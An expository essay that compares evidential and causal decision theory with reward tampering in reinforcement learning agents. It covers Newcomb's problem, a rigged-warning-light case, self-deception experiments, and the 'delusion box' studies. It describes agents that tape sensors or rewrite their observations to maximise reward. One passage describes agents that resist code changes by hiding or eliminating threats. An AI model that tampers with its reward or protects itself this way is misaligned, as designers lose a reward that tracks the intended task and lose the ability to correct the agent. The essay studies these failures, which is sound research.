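# Managing the news versus causing outcomes in reinforcement learning agents

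## News, causes and rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by reward. The program acts, receives a number that its designers intend as a measure of how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to receive higher numbers. The number comes from a source such as a sensor, a scoring program or a person with a button, and a program that can act on the world can sometimes act on that source as well. For example, a robot might have the job of keeping a workshop floor clean. A dust sensor takes a reading of the floor every few minutes, and software turns the reading into a reward of 1 for "clean" and 0 for "dirty". The robot can earn the reward by sweeping, but it can also put tape over the sensor, which makes every reading "clean" and leaves the dust on the floor.

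Philosophers have long argued over a fault that sounds much like the robot's. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. Critics complain that people who followed it would do things because they are good signs, even when they bring about nothing good. David Lewis called this managing the news. A better decision theory should fix the robot's fault if it is the same one, but the tape will stay on the sensor if the two faults only look alike.

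### Rewards and what they stand for

The standard picture of reinforcement learning has an agent and an environment that exchange signals in turn. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets it out through AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent: the agent sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. Then the cycle repeats. The rule by which the agent picks its actions from what it has observed, possibly with some randomness, is its policy. The rewards from a whole run add up to the return, in which later rewards usually count for less:

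G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, meaning the average over everything that chance might do. Many algorithms get there by learning a value for each action,

Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a],

which is the return to expect given that the agent is in situation s and takes action a. The simplest way to estimate it is to keep a record: each time the agent takes a in s, note the return that follows, and average. The vertical bar means "given", and much of the dispute about tampering and evidence turns on it.

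These formulas do not mention floors or dust. The designers' intended task is a clean floor, but the robot receives an observed reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the observed reward as the output of an implemented reward function, which converts information about the state of the world into a real number for the agent to maximise. This reward can differ from the intended task because the designers asked for the wrong thing. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates this with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter when a genie granted the wish literally. The reward can also differ from the task because the measurement fails. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe an agent that prefers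 states in which a sensory error yields the maximum reward while the true reward is small. The robot can cause such an error with a strip of tape.

Reward tampering occurs when an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward, either by feeding that process false input or by rewriting the program that computes the reward. An older, looser name for it is wireheading, which goes back to a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recounts that the rats stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking natural rewards like food. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue that any generally intelligent agent that maximises reward has an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor, and they conclude that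 ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor way to give such agents goals.

### Two kinds of expected utility

The main rival of EDT is causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. Both theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility, and they disagree about how to calculate it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two calculations in a common form. They divide the state of the world into factors that lie causally downstream of the act A, which they call C, and upstream factors K. "Upstream" covers everything the act does not causally influence: the past, a prediction somebody has already made, the weather. The function u gives the utility of the resulting outcome. Then the value of an act is

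EDT: V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) · Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K) · Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) · u(K, C, A)

The formulas differ in a single term. EDT weights each upstream possibility by its probability given the act, Pr(K | A), so an act can score well merely because it would be evidence that the world was already in good shape. CDT uses the plain probability Pr(K), which is the same for every act. Both theories treat downstream effects identically, so when the acts carry no information about upstream factors, Pr(K | A) equals Pr(K) and the theories rank the options in the same order. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow informally describes a causal decision theorist as trying to improve the world and an evidential one as trying to get good news about it.

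The standard case in which they part is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the player may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already filled the boxes: it put the million in if it foresaw that the player would take only the opaque box, and left that box empty otherwise. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give the predictor a record of 99% correct predictions. With utility equal to dollars, an evidential reasoner computes:

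One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

A causal reasoner starts from some probability p that the million is already in the box. Since the choice cannot alter the contents, p is the same for both choices. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever p is, and whether the box is full or empty. The evidential calculation favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, so the conflict arises even when the predictor is far less than 99% reliable. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

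MacDermott and colleagues use a causal graph to explain the correlation between choice and prediction. The player's predisposition towards one box or two influences both the choice and the prediction. A correlation that comes from a common cause like this is called confounding. An evidential reasoner conditions on the choice, computing E[U | D = d], and so treats the choice as evidence about the predisposition and therefore about the money. A causal reasoner computes E[U | do(D = d)], where "do" means setting the choice from outside, so that the predisposition no longer influences it.

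The two quantities also require different data. We can estimate the first by observing what similar players choose and win. Estimating the second takes a randomised experiment, in which an outsider assigns choices that the predictor could not have foreseen.

### Lewis's charge

The objection to EDT doesn't depend on an exotic predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished the two kinds of expected utility in 1978, illustrated it with a story about King David. David wants to summon Bathsheba, another man's wife, but fears a revolt. He has read that kings are either charismatic or not, depending on their birth and early childhood, and that uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly. Revolts against uncharismatic kings often succeed because of the kings' sneaky, ignoble bearing, not because of their injustice. Summoning Bathsheba would be unjust,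 so it would be a sign that David lacks charisma and that his throne is in danger. Under EDT, he should therefore abstain. But abstaining would not make him more charismatic or a revolt less likely, so he would be giving up something he wants only for an encouraging sign.

In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) wrote that the form of decision theory that leaves causes out recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", because its followers seek good news about things they cannot control. He granted that this noncausal theory works when the causal relations are right for it, as they very often are. He also knew that many philosophers who fully understood the issues disagreed with him about Newcomb's problem.

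Ellery Eells defends EDT by appealing to self-knowledge. An agent's choice comes from its beliefs and desires, and the agent can usually notice these before acting. David already knows that he wants to send for Bathsheba. If that desire is what indicates an uncharismatic king, he already has the bad news, and sending for her gives him no further evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein doubt that this defence clearly succeeds in Newcomb's problem, but they also doubt that the problem is good evidence for Lewis's charge. Functional decision theory, a newer view that asks what would follow if one's decision procedure had a different output, also favours taking one box. Its adherents believe their procedure influences the prediction, so they take one box to bring about a good result, not just to receive a sign of one. Taking one box therefore doesn't prove that an agent is managing the news, and a convincing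 case against EDT has to rest on something other than Newcomb's problem.

### Tampering as news management

King David abstains because a secure king would abstain, and the robot tapes its sensor to get the "clean" reading that a clean floor would produce. Both pursue a sign of a good outcome without bringing about the outcome itself. This similarity is the intuitive argument for linking tampering to evidential reasoning. The mathematical argument is that the value a reinforcement learner assigns to an action, E[G | s, a], is an expectation conditional on the action, whereas causal decision theory would use the expectation under an intervention, do(a). An agent that averages the returns that followed each action does not record why they followed. On this view, reinforcement learning has the form of evidential decision theory built in, and we should expect it to lead to tampering.

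Several authors have made parts of this claim. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) applied Lewis's phrase "managing the news" to AI design, as an objection to having a machine evaluate its options by conditioning on them. They describe an agent for which taking the optimal action would be a sign that cosmic rays had compromised it. Conditional on taking that action, the agent expects to pay a large sum to have itself reset, so it may rank the best action below a worse one. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an agent which learns its goal from a message can never separate the message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion. In philosophy,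 Isaacs and Levinstein describe a prisoner who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and so pays to rig a warning light.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, makes the most exact connection between rewards and decision theory. He considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, where the score is the overseer's estimate of how much utility the action achieved. Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's problem and the overseer sees the choice but never the money. The natural estimate is the ordinary conditional expectation, so with a 99% predictor the overseer awards 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two. An agent that maximises its score then takes one box, even if it is a strict causal reasoner, because its choice causes the higher score. Oesterheld remarks that an overseer who is a causal decision theorist might worry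 that scoring this way makes the agent "EDT-ish". She could score by E[U | do(a)] instead, and two-boxing would then score 1,000 more than one-boxing. If she eventually sees the money, the agent's decision theory determines its choice, and hers no longer matters. Oesterheld leaves open which theory describes existing learning algorithms. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues later took up that question for algorithms that learn action values, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*.

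### Tampering as plain causation

The rival claim is that the robot acts to cause reward, not to get good news. Tape over the sensor causes "clean" readings, and the readings cause reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats tampering as an actual means to reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, makes the same point about the rats. Pressing the bar sent current through the wire, so the rat's action increased its reward. A reinforcement learning agent that seizes its own reward signal also increases its reward through its own action.

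Suppose that the floor is dirty, that sweeping leaves it clean nine times in ten, and that the choice carries no information about anything upstream. If u is the reward, taping is worth 1 and sweeping 0.9 under both EDT and CDT, because the reading is downstream of the choice and both theories treat downstream factors the same way. If u is instead 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, sweeping is worth 0.9 and taping 0, again under both theories. In this example, the robot's choice depends on what it values and not on which of the two decision theories it uses.

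An evidential reasoner that cared about the floor would have no reason to tape over the sensor, either. It conditions on everything it knows, including the fact that it has just covered the sensor, so it would not treat a "clean" reading as evidence of a clean floor. Isaacs and Levinstein cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed's similar observation that a person would be foolish to swallow a pill that makes them believe everything is fantastic, and that EDT does not recommend doing so. By the evidential calculation, their own prisoner can benefit from rigging the light only because his captors erase his memory between flashes.

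The mathematical half of the linking claim is weaker than it looks. Conditioning on the action in E[G | s, a] gives a different answer from intervening on it only when something other than the action explains why good returns follow it. A learner that tries its actions at random, as many do early in training, is in effect running a randomised experiment on itself, so the conditional average and the causal effect usually coincide. They differ if a predictor can anticipate the learner, or if the data come from somebody else's choices. Suppose the robot learns from the records of a human caretaker who could see the floor and rested on days when it was already clean. In the records, resting goes with clean floors. A robot that could not see the floor and took those frequencies as its own conditional probabilities would rest on dirty days too, so the evidential form can do harm even when no one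 has tampered with the sensor.

Either diagnosis can be right, so each case has to be judged on its details, mainly by asking what the agent values (the quantity its choices maximise), whether its act causes that thing or only indicates it, and whether EDT and CDT would choose differently. The player who takes one box on evidential grounds values money, performs an act that indicates the million without causing it, and chooses differently from a causal reasoner. The robot with the tape values its reward, causes it, and would do the same under either theory. For Oesterheld's overseen agent, the answers depend on whether the goal is taken to be the agent's score or the money its overseer wants. If the goal is the score, the agent is a competent causal reasoner whose act produces that score. If the goal is the money, the agent takes one box because one-boxers tend to be rich, and a causal reasoner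 would have taken both.

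## The rigged warning light

Isaacs and Levinstein wanted to test Lewis's charge without Newcomb's problem, so they looked for a case in which EDT gives plainly bad advice that its main rivals reject. In their case, called Torture, a prisoner can pay to interfere with a warning light. Like the robot with the tape, he would be tampering with an instrument that reports on something he cares about.

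### John's dollar

An organisation has abducted a man named John. His captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell with a light that flashes once per round. The light flashes red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails, and green 90% of the time if it landed heads.

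John has a decision to make only when he sees red. His captors then offer to rig the device for $1, so that it will flash red in any later round whatever the coin showed. Paying in round 1 therefore guarantees red in round 2, and paying in round 2 wastes the dollar. The captors then erase his memory, so whenever he sees red he cannot tell which round it is or whether he has paid before. But he is certain that he decides the same way every time. He cares a little about money and much more about avoiding torture.

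John now sees a red light. By the causal calculation, he should keep his dollar, since nothing he does can change how the coin landed. Functional decision theory also recommends keeping it, because his decision procedure doesn't influence the coin either, but EDT recommends paying.

If John refuses, the red light leaves him with a 0.9 chance of torture. If he pays, he can infer that he pays at every red light, so his two flashes must be red-red or green-red. Red-green is impossible because his first payment would have forced the second light to be red. In the red-red case, only the first flash carries information, and the chance of torture is 0.9. In the green-red case, both flashes are unrigged and cancel out, which leaves a chance of 0.5. Since he doesn't know which case he is in, his overall chance is between 0.5 and 0.9, which is better news than the 0.9 he gets if he refuses.

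To get an exact figure, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second fair coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the other way round. Suppose John sees a dim red light. If his policy is to refuse, the dim light had a 0.9 chance of being red after tails and a 0.1 chance after heads, whichever round it came in:

Pr(torture | dim red, refuse) = (½ × 0.9) / (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

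If his policy is to pay, the order matters. After tails, a dim light that comes first is red with probability 0.9. A dim light that comes second is red with probability 0.99, which is 0.9 for the cases where John saw red first and rigged the device, plus 0.1 × 0.9 for the cases where he saw green first and then an honest red. The average is 0.945. After heads the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.19, with an average of 0.145. So:

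Pr(torture | dim red, pay) = (½ × 0.945) / (½ × 0.945 + ½ × 0.145) = 0.4725 / 0.545 ≈ 0.867

Paying lowers the conditional chance of torture by about 3.3 percentage points. Even if John pays in both rounds, EDT favours paying as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

### Diluting the bad news

We can see where the 3.3 points come from by counting flashes among 1,000 prisoners who never pay and 1,000 who always pay at a red light, assuming that every frequency matches its probability.

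| Per 1,000 prisoners | Never pay | Always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who suffer torture | 500 | 500 |
| Red flashes they see | 900 | 945 |
| Red flashes the other prisoners see | 100 | 145 |
| Share of red flashes that precede torture | 90% | 86.7% |
| Share of green flashes that precede torture | 10% | 6.0% |

The payments don't spare anyone from torture. They only affect 90 prisoners who would have seen red and then green, and who now see red twice. Half of these prisoners are due for torture and half for release, so each group gets 45 more red flashes. The total rises from 900 to 945 for prisoners due for torture and from 100 to 145 for those due for release, which lowers the ratio from 9:1 to about 6.5:1. Red flashes are now more common but a weaker sign of torture, while green flashes are rarer and more reassuring.

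The direction of the rigging doesn't matter much here, though it may look odd that someone who wants good news would pay to see more red lights when a tampering robot would force the favourable reading. If the dollar forced green instead of red, the same count would give 495 red flashes before torture and 95 before release, so torture would follow about 84% of red flashes. An evidential reasoner looking at a red light would pay for that too.

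Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a person with rare but painful migraines. A company can predict the attacks and sends a warning the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. Nobody should buy the false warnings, since they don't prevent migraines. An agent following EDT wouldn't buy them either, because the risk of a migraine is the same with or without them. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid for false ones. John is in that position, and his only way to get evidence that he paid in the past is to pay now.

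The case also turns a familiar argument for EDT against it. Defenders of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Two-boxers answer that the comparison is unfair, since one-boxers tend to walk into rooms that already contain a million dollars. In the prison, people who refuse to pay face the same coin as people who pay and are tortured equally often, but they keep their money. They do better on average, and everyone can see this in advance.

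### Why rigging a signal usually gains nothing

In ordinary circumstances an evidential reasoner has no motive to rig a signal. Let H be the bad outcome, e a possible reading of the instrument and A the act of leaving the instrument alone or altering it. By the rules of probability,

Σ_e Pr(e | A) · Pr(H | e, A) = Pr(H | A)

The term Pr(H | e, A) is the posterior, the probability of H after the reading. The equation means that the expected posterior equals the prior, Pr(H | A), which is the probability before the reading. A good reading would raise the probability of H and a bad one would lower it, but these possible changes average to zero in advance. If the agent knows it has rigged the instrument to give the same reading in every case, the reading carries no information and the posterior is certain to equal the prior. An agent can raise the expected posterior only if the act itself affects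 H or is evidence about H.

For example, suppose John's captors leave his memory alone. He sees red in round 1 and knows the round, so his chance of torture is 0.9. If he refuses to pay, the next light will be red with probability 0.82, which would raise the chance to about 0.988, or green with probability 0.18, which would lower it to 0.5. The average is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9. If he pays, the next light will certainly be red, but the chance will stay at 0.9 because he will know that his payment caused it. Paying gains him nothing under either theory. The same holds if he chooses a policy before the first flash, because his chance of torture is then one half whatever he plans to do.

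Two features of the story create the disagreement. Because of the memory erasure, John doesn't know whether his red light is the first or one that he may have rigged himself. Because he is certain that he always makes the same choice, his present choice is evidence about what he did in the other round. If his choice at a dim light were no evidence about his choice at a bright one, the chance of torture would be the same whether he paid or not, and under EDT he should keep the dollar. For readers who regard memory loss as a failure of rationality, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing the two rounds with twins who are sure they will make the same choice.

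They also remark, without showing the calculation, that John would rank paying at every red light above mixed policies such as paying only at bright ones. This seems to be a mistake. At a dim red light, the policy of paying only at bright lights gives the same 0.867 and costs less, because the payment that matters is one John might have made earlier, at a bright light. The case still works if John is certain that he treats bright and dim lights alike, but the mistake confirms that paying now only gives him evidence about another payment.

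EDT can also recommend avoiding information for a different reason. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the player pays them $1. An evidential player who knew the contents would take both boxes whatever they were, so a reliable predictor would probably have left the opaque box empty. A player who doesn't know the contents will take only the opaque box and probably find $1 million in it. EDT therefore recommends paying the $1. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than John's payment because the fee prevents a later choice that the player already regards as a mistake, while no later choice depends on whether John rigs the light.

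### Defences of EDT

Ahmed (2021) argues in *Evidential Decision Theory* that people decide better by considering what their choices reveal than by considering what they cause. He had responded to Lewis's comparison to an ostrich before Isaacs and Levinstein published their case. They report his point that "ostrich-like" has several senses, and that every standard decision theory is ostrich-like in some of them while not even EDT is in others. He prefers to reserve the term for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking his cheering pill, and EDT does not recommend this.

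John is not an ostrich by Ahmed's standard, because his belief is accurate: 86.7% of the red flashes that payers see precede torture. Isaacs and Levinstein don't want to argue over the definition. They think EDT's advice to John is bad because the theory counts news as a benefit. The definition matters more for the comparison with tampering, because an agent that corrupts its own beliefs has a different fault from one that believes only what its evidence supports but spends money to change what that evidence will be.

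Another defence of EDT, from Ellery Eells, appeals to self-knowledge. Philosophers call it the tickle defence, after the inclination, or "tickle", that agents can notice in themselves before they act. If the inclination already provides all the evidence that the act would, then Pr(K | A, tickle) = Pr(K | tickle) for every upstream factor K, and EDT agrees with CDT. Gallow gives three reasons why this won't always work. People may be unable to observe their own beliefs and desires. They may know their beliefs and desires but not what choice these will lead to. And they may choose without reflection and so notice no tickle, though we can still ask whether EDT would approve of the choice.

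Isaacs and Levinstein think the defence fails more clearly in John's case, because he rigs the light by actually paying, not by feeling the urge to pay. This answer is convincing as long as John is certain that he makes the same choice in both rounds. They describe this certainty as a simplification the case doesn't need, but relaxing it may help Eells. Suppose the two choices match only because both come from John's anxious temperament, and he can feel the anxiety now. Then the anxiety already gives him most of the evidence about the other round that his choice could provide.

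In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, two AI researchers had earlier built a case to escape Eells's defence. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He then sends a message asking for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Given the message, paying implies no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing implies a scandal and a loss of $150 million, so EDT recommends paying. An agent with this policy loses about $100.2 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $0.6 million. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the case counts against EDT, but they prefer their own because it needs no exotic predictor and John manipulates the signal himself.

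Another possible repair is to require that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it is still the best option once the agent has settled on it. (The same requirement comes up for learning agents that face predictors.) Once John has settled on paying, he already believes that he paid at any earlier red light. His chance of torture is then 0.867 whether or not he hands over this dollar, so he would do better to keep it, and only refusing is ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that such a rule would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they reply that their target is the classic theory and that ratifiability rules sometimes forbid every available act.

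The most technical dispute concerns what John learns when he sees red without knowing the time. It resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what a person should believe on waking if she may have woken before and forgotten it. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, John learns only that he sees red at least once. Paying cannot change the chance of that, because he can pay only after he has seen red. The chance of torture would then be about 0.84 whether he pays or not, and under EDT he should keep the dollar. Most specialists reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein added the bright and dim lights so that their argument wouldn't depend on whether it is true. With one light of each kind, John never has the same experience twice. Paying does change the chance that he sees a dim red light at least once, so even supporters of the thesis get 0.867.

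### News about what an act improves

Gallow sides with Lewis about Newcomb's problem but thinks causal decision theorists go too far by ignoring all the news an act brings. An act can be evidence about what the world has already provided, which a chooser should ignore. It can also be evidence about how much good the act itself will do, and Gallow thinks a chooser should count that.

The argument starts from a case called Death in Damascus. A traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted the traveller would choose. He tends to guess Damascus, so the traveller has a 90% chance of meeting him in Damascus and a 60% chance of meeting him in Aleppo. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let a be the traveller's probability of going to Aleppo. By the causal calculation, Aleppo is worth 9 − 5a and Damascus 1 + 5a. Aleppo is better while a is below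 0.8, but a traveller who chooses it for that reason becomes confident of going there, and then Damascus is better, so neither journey is ratifiable. Gallow objects that this reversal is entirely predictable, and that a good theory would take it into account from the start.

Gallow's alternative measures how much better an act A would be than its alternative B, on the assumption that the agent chooses A:

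I(A, B) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) · [u(A, K) − u(B, K)]

Gallow's theory keeps EDT's term Pr(K | A) but applies it to the difference in value between the two acts, so any value they share cancels out. A traveller who chooses Aleppo can expect 4 there and would expect 6 in Damascus, a difference of −2. One who chooses Damascus can expect 1 there and would expect 9 in Aleppo, a difference of −8. Either choice is evidence that the other city would be better, but the expected difference is smaller for Aleppo, so the theory recommends Aleppo.

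In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes adds the same sum whatever the predictor did, so the new measure favours taking both, as CDT does. It also favours refusing in John's case, since refusing leaves him a dollar better off whatever the coin showed. With three or more options, however, the pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, and Gallow then has to discard the weakest of them. In rare cases the theory also favours an act that would do less good than some alternative in every possible state of the world.

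### Hearts and cold water

People also seem to arrange favourable signs for themselves. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water, exercise, and then put the arm back in the water. Between the two trials, according to Dean (2023) in *Self-Deception In Psychology*, the students heard a short lecture claiming that there are two types of heart, one associated with better health and a longer life. Half were told that people with the healthier type tolerate cold water better after exercise, and half were told that they tolerate it worse. The researchers had invented all of these claims. On the second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they believed indicated a healthier heart.

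Enduring cold water for a longer or shorter time does not change what type of heart someone has. When the researchers asked the students whether they had altered their times on purpose, 29 denied it and 9 admitted it. About 60% of the deniers believed they had the healthier heart, against 20% of those who admitted it. Tversky later said, according to the Stanford University News Service, that denying the attempt is "an essential step to making the inference that you are in better health". This fits the rule about expected posteriors, since a student who knows that she held on longer to get a good result has learned nothing about her heart. Denial hides from her that she influenced the signal, just as memory erasure hides this from John. But one group had only nine students, so the difference in beliefs is weak evidence, and the students who felt healthier may have been more willing to deny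 the attempt.

Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many deniers believed they had not tried to shift their tolerance, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, accepts that the students acted on a motive but sees no need for the hidden belief. They only had to want a healthy heart and believe that a shift would be a sign of one. People can act on a motive without recognising it at any level. If Mele is right, the experiment illustrates Gallow's first objection to the tickle defence, because these students failed to notice the inclination that Eells expects agents to notice.

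Later experiments produced similar behaviour. *Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014) reports that women changed their tolerance of pain to get a good sign about the future quality of their skin, while their judgements of effort moved in the opposite direction. The same pattern appeared in a picture-search task that supposedly measured self-control. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer) proposes that people intervene on their own behaviour and then treat the result as if they had merely observed it, and that they can do this only when it is unclear how much of the behaviour they chose. This distinction between observing and intervening is the one that separates E[U | D = d] from E[U | do(D = d)].

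This doesn't establish that people follow EDT. A student who wanted a healthy heart and knew her own motives would have no evidential reason to hold on longer. A student who wanted only to feel reassured, or to impress the experimenter, was causing that by holding on longer, so a causal reasoner could have done the same.

Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment avoids part of this difficulty, because a deliberate vote can still be evidence of how like-minded people will vote. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine an election's margin of victory. A student's own vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but only one theory made it a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote. Some of them may have thought their vote would induce the others to turn out, in which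 case they were mistaken about causes rather than reasoning evidentially.

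## The delusion box

The students in the cold water could reassure themselves only by overlooking their own part in the result. An agent that values its readings, rather than what they measure, can knowingly rewrite those readings and still get everything it values. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by giving four idealised agents a "delusion box", a device for altering their own observations.

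### Four agents and a box

Observations from the outside world pass through the box before they reach the agent, and the box runs a program that the agent supplies. Each action has two parts, a program d for the box and an ordinary action for the world. If the world produces the observation oₑ, the agent receives o = d(oₑ). At first the program passes everything through unchanged. A robot that tapes over its dust sensor has in effect chosen a d that turns every reading into "clean".

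The four agents are variants of Hutter's AIXI. Each starts with a prior probability ρ for every computer program that might be its environment, discards the programs that its observations contradict, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run such an agent, so lack of intelligence can't explain what it does with the box. They differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future.

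The reinforcement-learning agent values the reward that arrives as part of its observation, and it can program the box to replace that reward with 1, the maximum. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because it yields 1 if the box exists and cannot yield less than 0 otherwise. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore start using the box at the latest when

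P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.6 on average, the threshold is about 0.71. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to become that confident.

The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which it can do only once, and every step of delay halves the value. The agent recognises the goal by its observations, so the box can play the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching the goal. Suppose this series takes 3 steps and reaching the goal without the box takes 10. Using the box is then worth at least P/2³, and not using it is worth 1/2¹⁰, so the agent will use the box if P exceeds 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%.

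The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. In a complicated world, it makes many errors before it learns the rules. It makes fewer errors learning that the world contains a delusion box than learning everything else about the world. Once the agent believes that the box more likely than not exists, it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros.

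The knowledge-seeking agent tries to obtain a history of observations h that is as improbable as possible under its prior ρ. Its utility is −ρ(h), measured at a fixed future time, and an improbable history is valuable because it rules out many candidate environments. Once the agent knows the box exists, the output of a program it wrote itself rules out nothing, but the outside world can still surprise it. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently. They argue this only for an ideal version that already knows which environment it is in, and they present most of their results as informal arguments, not proofs.

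In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard points out that the last conclusion depends on what the box can do. If its programs can produce random observations, each random symbol makes the history less probable, so the agent can raise its utility without learning anything about the world. He also objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is very specialised. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence, but a robot that seeks only knowledge has no particular reason to do practical tasks such as sweeping a floor.

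Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a human drug user, except that the agent can still observe the world accurately because it needs to overwrite only its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up accurate observations. Accurate observation becomes useful when the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative code is a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. The agent then receives the maximum reward exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could get by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. An agent that secures its future reward in this way is planning by cause and effect rather than managing the news.

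### Utility over observations or over the world

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described a more general agent, the observation-utility maximiser. It applies its own utility function to its whole history of actions and observations, instead of adding up rewards that arrive from outside. This removes one motive for tampering, because the agent rates possible futures with its current function. Swapping that function for one that is easier to satisfy doesn't in itself raise a future's rating.

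Hibbard (2011) proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent will never change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement and if the environment can neither read nor write its program. But the delusion box alters the observations that the function takes as input, not the function itself. If the function counts "clean" readings, taping the sensor still gives the highest score. Designers could subtract points for histories in which the agent taped the sensor, but they would also have to anticipate every other way to fake a reading.

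Hibbard's own proposal is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then it computes utility from the state of the world according to the model. If q is the learned model and z is a possible history of the model's internal states, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

He illustrates the idea with his dogs, whose happiness is one of his motives. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film would change what he sees but not his estimate of how they are doing.

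In one of his two worked examples, the world contains a variable s that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value of s. It can switch on a delusion box that shows it any value it chooses. With the box off, it can be sure of three guesses in every four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, it would lose track of s and average 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

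For this to work, the agent must have learned that s and its observation of s differ. It learns this by trying the box during a training period. When it switches the box on for a step or two and then off again, the observation returns to its earlier value, so something other than the observation must have stored that value. Hibbard's agents favour short models, so an agent that had never tried the box might use a single variable for both the world and the reading. A robot that had only used an accurate sensor could then equate "clean floor" with the sensor reading and tape the sensor after all.

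Hibbard acknowledges several limits. He gives two examples rather than a general proof. The designers must specify what they value, such as "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has a model, and the specification may match nothing in the model the agent later learns. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation, so it has no positive reason to keep its sensors accurate. An inaccurate model also causes problems, but Hibbard regards this as a simpler failure than wireheading, like that of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

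### Values and decision theories compared

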